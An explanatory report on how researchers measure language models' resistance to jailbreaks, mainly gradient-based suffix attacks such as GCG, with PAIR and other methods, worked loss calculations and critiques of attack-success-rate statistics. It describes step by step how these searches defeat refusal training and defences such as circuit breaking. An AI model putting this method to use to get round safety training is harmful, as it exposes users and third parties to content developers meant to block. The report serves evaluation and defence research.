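# Measuring how well language models resist gradient-based adversarial prompts

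## What is an adversarial prompt, and what does a resistance rate claim?

An adversarial prompt, commonly called a jailbreak, is an input built to make a language model produce output that its developers trained it to refuse. People write some of these prompts by hand and use programs to generate others. This report focuses mainly on programs that use the model's gradients, the same kind of derivatives used to train it, to search for text that makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made this kind of search work reliably with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which has been the usual reference attack since.

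Researchers commonly measure how well a model resists attack by running such attacks against it and reporting the share of requests that get through, or the share that don't. This rate depends on many of the experimenter's decisions, so it isn't a property of the model alone.

### What happens between a request and a refusal

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36.

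A setting called the temperature controls how the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. At higher values, it picks less probable tokens more often, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

A model trained only on internet text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples and ratings of the behavior they want, until a refusal becomes the likely response to a harmful request. The harmful answer is still possible but improbable. An adversarial prompt is a change to the input that makes that answer probable again.

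As Zou and colleagues describe, software wraps the user's text in a chat template before the model processes it, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. It usually also puts a system prompt in front, which is a standing instruction from the developer or operator. The user controls only the middle of this sequence. A gradient-based attack typically leaves the request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens that is often unreadable. Because the model computes its probabilities from the whole sequence, the suffix may stop working if the system prompt or template changes.

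An attacker needs white-box access, meaning the model's weights and architecture, to compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. A black-box attacker can still optimise a prompt on an open model and then send it to a closed one. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on openly available models and used them to get objectionable answers from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

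### Three ways to find the prompt

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of an attack in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences. The attacker takes a request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into another prompt. The model responds, and a judge decides whether the response fulfils the original request. The judge may be a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model. It compares the response with the original request because the transformed prompt may look nothing like what the attacker wants.

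Attacks differ mainly in how they make the transformation. A gradient search such as GCG repeatedly swaps single tokens of the suffix, using gradients to choose which swaps to try.

A second family of attacks uses another language model to write the prompts. The standard example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023). An attacker model receives the harmful objective and instructions for using persuasion techniques such as role-play or an appeal to authority, then writes a candidate prompt. The model under attack responds, and a judge scores the response. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, response and score and writes a new version. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, each with up to three rounds, for a maximum of 90 prompts.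 PAIR needs only black-box access, and its prompts read as ordinary language.

Fixed templates are the oldest of the three and take the least effort. A person writes a scenario with a gap in it, and the attacker inserts each request into the gap unchanged.

Chao and colleagues tried all three on the same 100 requests. The table covers Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, two open models from 2023.

| Attack | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama 2 | Queries per success on Vicuna |
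|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 10 |
| GCG | 56% | 2% | about 256,000 |
| Ten human-written templates, average | 56% | 0% | not reported |

Llama 2 was far more resistant than Vicuna to every attack, and that difference seems reliable. The ranking of the attacks is less reliable. PAIR could make up to 90 attempts at each request and stopped as soon as the judge rated one successful. The template figure is an average over ten templates that Chao and colleagues chose because they were the most successful, and they warn that the comparison is not necessarily fair. The tie between GCG and the templates on Vicuna therefore doesn't show that the two are equally strong.

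The three families also partly overlap. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that some attacks run a gradient search inside a hand-written template. Xu and colleagues divide the field into seven types by dominant mechanism, and group GCG with attacks that exploit a model's output probabilities and need no gradients. Three families are enough here, but resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the others. In the table, for example, Vicuna withstood GCG on 44% of requests and PAIR on 12%.

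### From successes to a resistance rate

Suppose a laboratory takes 100 harmful requests, runs an attack on each, and has a judge read what comes back. The judge counts 30 successes. The attack success rate, usually written ASR, is

ASR = requests with a judged success / all requests = 30/100 = 30%

and the resistance rate is one minus that, 70%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but it is usually the share of goals the attacker achieves. If an attacker sends 90 prompts for one request and succeeds with the last, that counts as one success out of one goal.

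The judge recorded no success on the other 70 requests, but the model may not have refused them all. It may have misunderstood the mangled prompt, answered off topic, or produced nonsense. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, so such scores should be read alongside scores for ability. Their benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports a resistance rate under the name "non-violating response rate", which counts responses.

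Nor do the 30 successes all belong to the attack. Some of those requests might have got an answer with no attack at all. Maple and colleagues therefore measure twice, with the plain request and with the attacked version, and subtract:

Resilience Gap = non-violating rate at baseline − non-violating rate under attack

Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, so resistance fell from 88.92% to 81.35%. Someone who saw only the rate under attack might blame the attacks for all 18.65 percentage points of failure, when they added 7.57. Three models produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues leave open whether these lower rates reflect real robustness, confusion over the transformed prompts, evaluator errors, or refusals triggered by prompts that look like jailbreaks, regardless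 of what they ask for.

Thirty of these 100 requests succeeded, but the claim that the model "resists 70% of attacks" is an inference about requests nobody has tried. In the statistical terms Chouldechova and colleagues use, the observed rate estimates an underlying probability of success, and people want to compare that probability. If the 100 requests were a random draw from a larger population, the usual 95% interval around 30% would run from about 21% to 39%. Benchmark requests are rarely drawn at random from any population, so the interval leaves out part of the uncertainty, perhaps most of it.

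### The choices behind the 70%

Chouldechova and colleagues formally describe what determines such a rate. Adapted to gradient-based attacks, their list has seven items, and changing any one of them can change the rate even if the model's weights stay the same.

- The requests: which harmful tasks the experimenter includes, and how many. Maple and colleagues use 264, spread evenly over eleven kinds of harm.
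- The attack, including the version of its code and its settings.
- The attack budget, or what the attacker may spend on each request. For GCG this is chiefly the number of search steps and the number of candidate suffixes per step; Chao and colleagues allowed 500 steps of 512 candidates.
- The number of responses that the judge gets to see. In a one-shot rate each request has one judged response. In an any-of-K rate the request counts as a success if at least one of K responses passes.
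- The judge, and the definition of success that it applies. Avoiding a refusal is a much lower bar than giving useful help.
- The model settings: system prompt, chat template, temperature and maximum length of the response. Chao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and generated 150 tokens.
- The source model, meaning the one on which the attacker optimised the prompt. It may be the model under attack or a different one.

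The first six of these and the attacker's level of access make up most of a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and of what counts as success. A resistance rate is a claim relative to a threat model. "This model resists 70%" is incomplete, much as "this drug has a 70% survival rate" is incomplete without saying which patients took it or how long doctors followed them. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that no one would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another, yet they find published comparisons of attack success rates that are just as mismatched.

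### Who relies on these rates

Researchers who propose a new attack use the rates to show that it beats an old one, as Chao and colleagues did with PAIR and GCG. Researchers who propose a defence compare the same model with and without it. Both arguments depend on a difference between two rates, so a bias that affected both rates equally would do limited harm, but biases often affect them unequally. Xu and colleagues add that even a correct rate can leave out what a defender needs to know, since two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different remedies.

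Model developers use resistance rates to compare successive releases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's internal set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If these are read as resistance rates, the share of requests that got past refusal fell from 41% to 8.5%. But the announcement does not specify the attacks, budget or judge, so an outsider cannot tell what kind of attacker the 91.5% applies to, or compare it with another company's figure.

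Benchmark organisations try to set common test conditions. MLCommons intended version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark for developers, deploying organisations, security researchers, auditors, policymakers and standards bodies, but cautioned that its evaluator's error rates were not yet low enough for high-stakes decisions. Version 1.0 covers single-turn, black-box attacks and excludes any that need access to a model's internal states, so a good score is not direct evidence that a model resists an attacker who has its weights and runs GCG on them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

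The method used to score responses can greatly change the resistance rate. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama 2 7B with GCG on 50 requests and collected one final response to each. The attack's success rate was 34% using a search for stock refusal phrases, which counts any response without one as a success, 4% using a trained classifier, and 18% using a larger language model with written scoring instructions. The resistance rate was therefore 66%, 96% or 82%, although the model and attack were the same and, by the paper's account, so were the responses. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check the verdicts against, so their experiment cannot show which figure is most accurate.

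Chao and colleagues had also tested GCG on Llama 2 7B, and their 2% success rate corresponds to a resistance rate of 98%. Compared with Nguyen and colleagues, they used different requests, twice as many search steps, a temperature of zero instead of 0.8, and a different judge. Nobody can tell from the two papers alone which of these differences changed the resistance rate.

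## How does a gradient-based attack find its prompt?

During training, software calculates how a small change to each of a language model's weights would change the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed and calculates how a small change to the input would change the probability of a particular reply.

This works almost directly with images. A pixel's brightness is a number, so a program can change it from 0.50 to 0.51 and still have an image. Researchers showed in 2014 that image classifiers are surprisingly easy to fool this way, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) recount in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*.

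Text has no values in between tokens. Even tokens with adjacent numbers can be unrelated; token 1,042 may be "tea" and token 1,043 a closing bracket. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, holding a 1 at the entry for this token and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies that list by a table of learned numbers and works with the result. The multiplication would also work on a mixture, say 0.9 of "tea" and 0.1 of "rain", so the gradient exists. But a step along the gradient lands on such a mixture, which nobody can type as a prompt, and rounding it to a real token can undo the step's progress.

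An attacker also cannot try every possible suffix. Falcon 7B, an open model from 2023, has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁹⁶ different suffixes of 20 tokens. Changing just one token of an existing suffix still leaves 1.3 million options, and testing each one requires running the model. Before GCG, some researchers reported that they could not get automatic search to produce reliable attacks.

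### From HotFlip to GCG

Attacks get around the problem by using the gradient to suggest which tokens are worth trying. HotFlip (2017) used the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors for this purpose. AutoPrompt (2020) did the same to build prompts that draw a particular behaviour from a language model. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) also lists a 2019 method by Wallace and colleagues among the forerunners.

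Zou and colleagues write that each part of GCG already existed in a very similar form, and that combining the parts carefully made the attack reliable. One of those parts is the choice of target.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and repeating the task, in the pattern "Sure, here is" plus the content of the request. They expected that a model that had begun this way would usually go on to answer. They rejected the option of making the model produce a full harmful answer word for word, because many different answers would do and the answer to one request is no use for another. Targeting only a first word such as "Sure" also fails, since a suffix could get that word by telling the model to drop the request and do something harmless.

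GCG's loss is the negative log-probability of that target string. If x is the whole input, including the chat template, the request and the suffix, and the target consists of tokens t₁ to t_H, then

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)]

The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin its response with the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a target with probability 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one with probability 0.10 has a loss of 2.30.

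### One step of the search

GCG starts from a placeholder suffix, 20 tokens long in the 2023 experiments, and repeats the following step.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each position of the suffix. This gives one number per position for every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how the loss would respond to mixing in a little of that token.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative numbers. Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256.
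3. Make a batch of copies of the suffix, 512 in their runs. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on every copy and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from there.

With these settings, the shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them. The original GCG algorithm replaces tokens in the suffix without changing its length, although Tan and colleagues describe it as appending tokens.

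A small invented case shows why the exact loss matters. Suppose someone wants a model to open its reply with "Good morning". The suffix has two positions, only five words can fill them (tea, hat, rain, frog and lamp), and it currently reads "lamp lamp". With this suffix the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.2, and "morning" after it a probability of 0.5. The target therefore has probability 0.10 and the loss is 2.30. From the gradient, the program estimates how much each swap would change the loss:

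| Position | tea | hat | rain | frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

Each shortlist holds two candidates: tea and hat for position 1, and rain and frog for position 2. The program picks three of these four swaps at random and runs the model with each one.

| Candidate | Loss estimated from the gradient | Actual probability of the target | Exact loss |
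|---|---|---|---|
| tea lamp | 0.90 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| hat lamp | 1.40 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| lamp rain | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

"Tea lamp" had the best estimate but was worse than the current suffix. The gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a whole token is a larger one. GCG keeps "lamp rain", which raises the probability of the target from 0.10 to 0.25. "Lamp frog" might have been better still, but the random draw left it out, so it was never tested.

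At each step, the published algorithm picks the best candidate without comparing it with the current suffix. If every candidate is worse than the current suffix, the loss goes up in that step, so the last suffix of a run may not be the best one.

AutoPrompt differs only in that it picks one position in advance and tests replacements just there. If it had picked position 1 in the example, it would have tested "tea" and "hat" and finished the step at 1.90. Zou and colleagues call this difference seemingly minor, but they found that it affected the results substantially when both methods used the same number of model runs.

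The method can also produce a universal suffix, one meant to work for many requests. The program sums the gradients and losses over several requests, and adds a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. It can also sum losses over several models, which is how Zou and colleagues made the suffixes they tried on commercial chatbots.

### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test the attack. Half of it consists of 500 harmful strings, and the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. The other half consists of 500 "harmful behaviours", which are ordinary requests, and the attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. They ran four methods for 500 steps each on the first 100 items of each half. Two of these, PEZ and GBDA, are older methods that search among mixtures of tokens.

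| Method | Strings, Vicuna 7B | Requests, Vicuna 7B | Strings, Llama 2 7B | Requests, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests to Vicuna, the result people usually cite, and AutoPrompt succeeded on 95. The gap is small because Vicuna is so easy to break that a worse optimiser does nearly as well. The methods differ far more when the model has to produce an exact string, 16 tokens long on average, because it can't comply in its own words. On that test, GCG was clearly the better optimiser.

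On Llama 2, one universal suffix that Zou and colleagues had optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones, whereas suffixes optimised separately for each request worked on only 56%. A search devoted to one request ought to do at least as well as one that has to serve many, so the separate searches probably missed suffixes that would have worked. If so, Llama 2 resisted 44% of the separate attacks partly because the search was weak.

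These figures are from 2023 and apply to that year's models. In 2025 Tan and colleagues ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model, and it succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o. They tested 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the 2023 total, so their result doesn't show how the newer model would fare against the full attack.

### Other ways to run the search

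Later work has changed almost every part of the step. Continuous relaxation returns to searching through mixtures of tokens, but tries to end at text that someone could type. In Geisler and colleagues' version, projected gradient descent (PGD), each position in the suffix holds non-negative weights over the whole vocabulary that add up to 1. The program takes an ordinary gradient step, which usually breaks these constraints, and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies them. A further correction concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. After every step, the program takes the heaviest token at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting text, and saves the text if it is the best so far.

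The older relaxations convert to real tokens differently. GBDA draws nearly discrete samples from a probability distribution over tokens, but it doesn't force the distribution itself to settle on one token. PEZ converts its mixtures to real tokens before each run of the model.

With 60 seconds per request on a 7B version of Vicuna, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%, according to a word-list judge. PGD's lead over GCG is too small to mean much on 100 prompts, though PGD reached the same strength with as little as a tenth of the computation. GBDA's 40% is far above the 4% that Zou and colleagues had measured for the same method on a 7B Vicuna. An older method's score in a new paper can depend heavily on how thoroughly it was tuned, and Geisler and colleagues had searched through more than a hundred configurations of GBDA before the comparison. They also used a different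 judge from Zou and colleagues.

They also found that prompts made of real tokens are much harder to find than effective mixtures. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can skip converting the mixture into tokens and feed it, or any other numerical input, directly into the model. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) call these embedding-level attacks in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* and point out that nobody can deploy them directly as text. Claims about a model's resistance to them therefore assume a different threat model from claims about its resistance to GCG.

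For text attacks, Ciosek and colleagues leave GCG's loss and its final selection as they are and replace only the gradient. Computing a gradient normally takes a backward pass through the network. They instead train a simple linear formula to predict the gradient from the numbers inside the model partway through a forward pass. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, this made the attack about 1.5 to 3 times as fast and left its success rate almost unchanged:

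| Model | GCG with exact gradient | GCG with predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

All the differences fall within the margins of error. A rough gradient is enough because checking the exact loss reveals its errors, as it did with "tea lamp" above. The formula works only for the model and kind of prompt it was fitted on, so a new model needs a new formula.

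As a control in the same experiment, Ciosek and colleagues appended random tokens to each request without any search. On Llama 2, 8.1% of the HarmBench requests succeeded this way, nearly half of GCG's 17.2%. Few papers report this baseline, and without it a reader may credit the whole success rate to the optimisation.

Tan and colleagues' variant, T-GCG, changes the selection step by borrowing from simulated annealing, a method that occasionally accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck near a mediocre one. It draws candidate tokens at random, with better gradient values making a token more likely, and its choice of the next suffix is also random and weighted toward better options. On Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured with a list of refusal phrases, but hardly changed when GPT-4o judged the responses. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier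 and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients and takes its candidates from a second language model, which makes the prompts readable, but the loss on the target string still determines which candidate is kept.

### Why a low loss is not a success

All of these searches minimise the loss on a few opening words, but the attacker wants the text that follows them. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) gives an example from Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google. GCG found a suffix that made the model begin with the target string more than 60% of the time, which is close to the minimum of the loss. The model then completed the reply harmlessly.

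Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, examined how common this is. They ran GCG on four open models with 50 requests and labelled 800 responses by hand. Besides outright refusals, they found incomplete responses, which stop after the opening or lack substance, and unfaithful ones, which stray from the request. For example, one model answered a request about planting a bomb with gardening advice on seeds and watering.

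As the loss fell, refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful responses replaced them, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues also skipped the search and wrote the target string into the start of the model's reply themselves, which brings the loss to zero, then let the model continue. Most replies still failed, so a weak search cannot explain the high failure rate.

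Models with nearly the same resistance rate can therefore behave quite differently. Zhu and colleagues scored a separate set of GCG runs with an automated judge of their own:

| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

Llama 2 mostly refused. Gemma 2 rarely did, and its 89% resistance came from replies that began as the attacker wanted but did not go on to fulfill the request. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to correct themselves after such an opening. A longer or better search for the same opening would do little to overcome that training.

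The fixed target also distorts comparisons between models, since a model may comply but begin its answer with different words. Llama 3 tends to begin a helpful reply with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the targets and reran GCG, the final losses fell and the success rate rose.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, isolated the effect without an attack or a harmful request. They asked various models for a blog post about a piece of software and measured the loss on a reply that starts "Sure, here's a blog post". The losses varied widely, whereas a neutral target would have produced similar losses across models. They were extremely high for several models with extra safety training, probably because that training had used openings of the same form. GCG starts at a disadvantage on such a model, and some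 of the model's apparent robustness reflects only how unlikely it is to produce one stock phrase.

### Changing what the attack aims at

An attacker can instead choose the target string separately for each model and request. AdvPrefix (Zhu et al.) generates many candidate openings and scores each on how likely the model already is to produce it and how often the model then goes on to give a complete and relevant answer. It then runs GCG unchanged with the highest-scoring opening as the target. With a 20-token suffix, the success rate rose from 12.8% to 54.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 42.0% on Gemma 2. On Llama 2, whose failures had mostly been plain refusals, it rose less, from 13.0% to 24.0%. The paper's headline rise on Llama 3, from 14% to 80%, comes from a looser setting in which GCG may rewrite the entire prompt and not just the suffix.

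Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to pick the targets and to score the results, which could make the new targets look better than they are. But they report that the relative gains also held under three other judges.

Geisler and colleagues go further and drop the single target. They look for the input x that maximises

E[R(y)], with responses y drawn from p(y | x)

where R(y) is a judge's score for how harmful the response y is. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this quantity is simply the probability that the model gives a harmful response. Nobody can compute it exactly, because there are far too many possible responses, so the attack estimates its gradient from a handful of them with REINFORCE, a method from 1992 for learning from rewards:

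gradient ≈ Σ (R(yᵢ) − bᵢ) × gradient of log p(yᵢ | x)

Here bᵢ is the average score of the other responses in the sample. Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each of the others gets 0.1 − 0.37 = −0.27. The search then makes the first response more likely and the rest less likely, and draws new responses at the next step. Ordinary GCG is the special case in which every sample contains only the target string, with a score of 1.

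Geisler and colleagues argue that their objective is consistent, meaning that a better value always goes with a stronger attack, at least as the number of sampled responses grows. In practice, they sample at most four responses per step and cut them off at 128 tokens. Beyer and colleagues doubt that a fully consistent loss is feasible for models that generate text, but they also want attacks to aim more directly at success. Because Geisler and colleagues' objective relies on a judge's scores, the search may raise those scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

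The choice of objective can greatly change measured resistance. Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 trained with a defence called circuit breaking. Replacing the fixed target with the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 50%. Anyone who tested only with the fixed target would have reported a resistance rate of 98%.

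## What does an attack success rate count?

An attack may produce one response per request or several hundred. To report that an attack succeeded on 30 of 100 requests, the experimenter has to combine all the responses to each request into a single verdict. Papers do this in different ways but usually call the result the "attack success rate".

### One set of responses, several rates

Suppose there are n requests and the model gives K responses to each. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge counts the j-th response to request i as a success, and 0 otherwise. Three rates are common:

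one-shot rate = (s₁₁ + s₂₁ + … + sₙ₁) / n

average over attempts = (sum of all the sᵢⱼ) / (n × K)

any-of-K rate = (number of requests with at least one sᵢⱼ equal to 1) / n

An invented case with four requests and five responses to each shows how far apart they can be.

| Request | Verdicts on the five responses |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

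The one-shot rate, computed from only the first column of verdicts, is 1/4, or 25%. The average over attempts is 6/20, or 30%. The any-of-5 rate is 3/4, or 75%.

The first two figures both estimate the chance that a single response succeeds. Using only the second response to each request would have given a rate of 50%, and using only the third would have given 0%. Averaging over attempts reduces this chance variation. The any-of-5 rate estimates the chance that at least one of five responses succeeds, so more data would not bring it closer to 30%.

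Many attacks stop at the first success. This doesn't change the any-of-K rate, but it gives the hardest requests the most weight in the average because they use the most attempts.

The names for these rates vary. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, call the one-shot rate ASR@1 and the any-of-N rate ASR@N, while Beyer and colleagues distinguish "single-trial" from "many-trial" attacks. "Top-1" is especially confusing because Chouldechova and colleagues found one large study that used it for an any-of-K rate and another that used it for the success rate of the single best prompt template. The second study picked the best template on the same requests it reported, which tends to inflate the reported rate.

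Two success rates for the same attack can count different things. GCG is normally a single-trial attack, in which the search runs to the end and the judge scores one response to the final suffix. In their GCG experiments, however, Beyer and colleagues judged a response at every step and counted a request as a success if any step had worked. Their figure of 77% for Llama 3.1 8B in one ordinary configuration therefore isn't comparable to the single-trial GCG rates that most other papers report.

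*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a prompt as successful only if all k repeated evaluations come out harmful. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rates of the tested attacks by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR's rate falling from 96% to 80%. Nearly all of the drop came from random variation in the judge's verdicts, since the rates stopped falling once the judge ran at temperature zero. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved a rate by ten points.

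The right count depends on the attacker. Feng and colleagues argue for the any-of-N rate at large N, because a real attacker can automate thousands of attempts and needs only one to work. This argument is more persuasive for someone running an open model at home than for someone attacking a commercial service. Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider can notice a flood of nearly identical queries, so an attacker targeting a commercial service would rather put more computation into a single prompt that is likely to work the first time. The any-of-K rate also assumes that the attacker can tell which of the K responses is the good one.

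### How 1% becomes 98%

The any-of-K rate rises with K even if the attack gets no better. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out the calculation for a single request in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The calculation assumes that each response succeeds independently with the same probability p.

One response fails with probability 1 − p. Two responses both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. At least one succeeds in every other case, so

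P(at least one success in K responses) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, a single response nearly always fails:

| Responses | Chance that all fail | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 90 | 40% | 60% |
| 392 | 2% | 98% |

Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 90 attempts per request. These attempts don't meet the independence assumption, because PAIR's attacker model generates each new prompt with the earlier failures in its context. The chance of success can therefore change from one attempt to the next, and the formula gives only a rough idea of how much 90 attempts raise the overall chance of success.

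Independence can also fail because the attempts are too alike. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports this problem in one part of its experiments. The attack encoded each request as one fixed string, and the model ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the 100 stored responses to a request differed only through small numerical effects of how the server groups queries. They amounted to one attempt repeated 100 times, but reading them would not have revealed this, since each was a genuine response. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

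### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to a single request. A benchmark contains many requests, each with its own probability pᵢ. Its expected any-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K over all of them. Applying the formula to the average probability overestimates this rate whenever the probabilities differ and K is more than one.

The error can be large. Suppose two models both have a one-shot rate of 1%. For the first model, every request has a 1% chance of success per response. For the second, one request in ten has a 10% chance per response and the others have none. After 392 responses per request, the any-of-K rate is about 98% for the first model and 10% for the second.

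Real data fall in between. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed records of Best-of-N jailbreaking, a 2024 attack that makes random changes to a request, such as altering capital letters, until one version works. For each of 159 HarmBench requests, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. At p = 0.01, it halves with every 69 further attempts. The average chance of failure across all requests fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, in which each halving multiplies the number of attempts needed by a fixed factor. This is because the easy requests succeed early, and those that remain have very small probabilities of success per attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception, since every request to it succeeded within the budget, leaving no such group to slow the rise in its success rate.

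Researchers still disagree about how exact this pattern is. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success rates under repeated sampling do not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent switch to faster growth at large N may be an artifact of the limited number of requests in the datasets.

Estimating each pᵢ from a small experiment and applying the formula can underestimate the success rate at large K. If a request has no successes in 100 responses, its estimated pᵢ is zero, so the formula gives it no chance of success at any K. But a request with pᵢ = 0.005 has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 responses, and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

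Feng and colleagues address this by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities of all the requests together. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the any-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. They tested three attacks on two models with one set of requests, and caution that a fitted curve applies only to the attack, model, judge and requests it was fitted on.

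### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues put these problems into a general framework from measurement theory in the social sciences. A reported rate estimates a probability, which has a definite value even if nobody runs the experiment. Four things determine that probability: a success criterion, a distribution of requests, a set of conditions such as the attacker's resources and knowledge, and the rule for combining attempts.

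The experiment uses a judge in place of the ideal success criterion and a list of perhaps 100 requests in place of the ideal distribution. Either substitution can make a comparison go wrong, so a sound comparison must meet two conditions.

First, the two rates must measure comparable quantities, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A rate based on one attempt per request and a rate that counts a success if any of 392 attempts works do not meet this condition. More requests, narrower confidence intervals and a significance test do not help, because even with unlimited data the two rates would converge to different quantities.

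Each rate must also measure what it is defined to measure. Two rates with the same definition can differ for reasons unrelated to safety if the requests are not harmful, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

Using an identical procedure on both sides of a comparison does not guarantee that the comparison is valid. If a developer accidentally included a benchmark in a new model's training data, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing for that model as it did for the old one. An identical procedure is also not always necessary. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both versions use the same definition of toxic speech.

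### 392 responses against one

The main case Chouldechova and colleagues examine is a 2023 comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation, an attack proposed by Huang and colleagues. Generation Exploitation changes how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities and needs no adversarial suffix. Huang and colleagues reported that it had a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that it was more effective.

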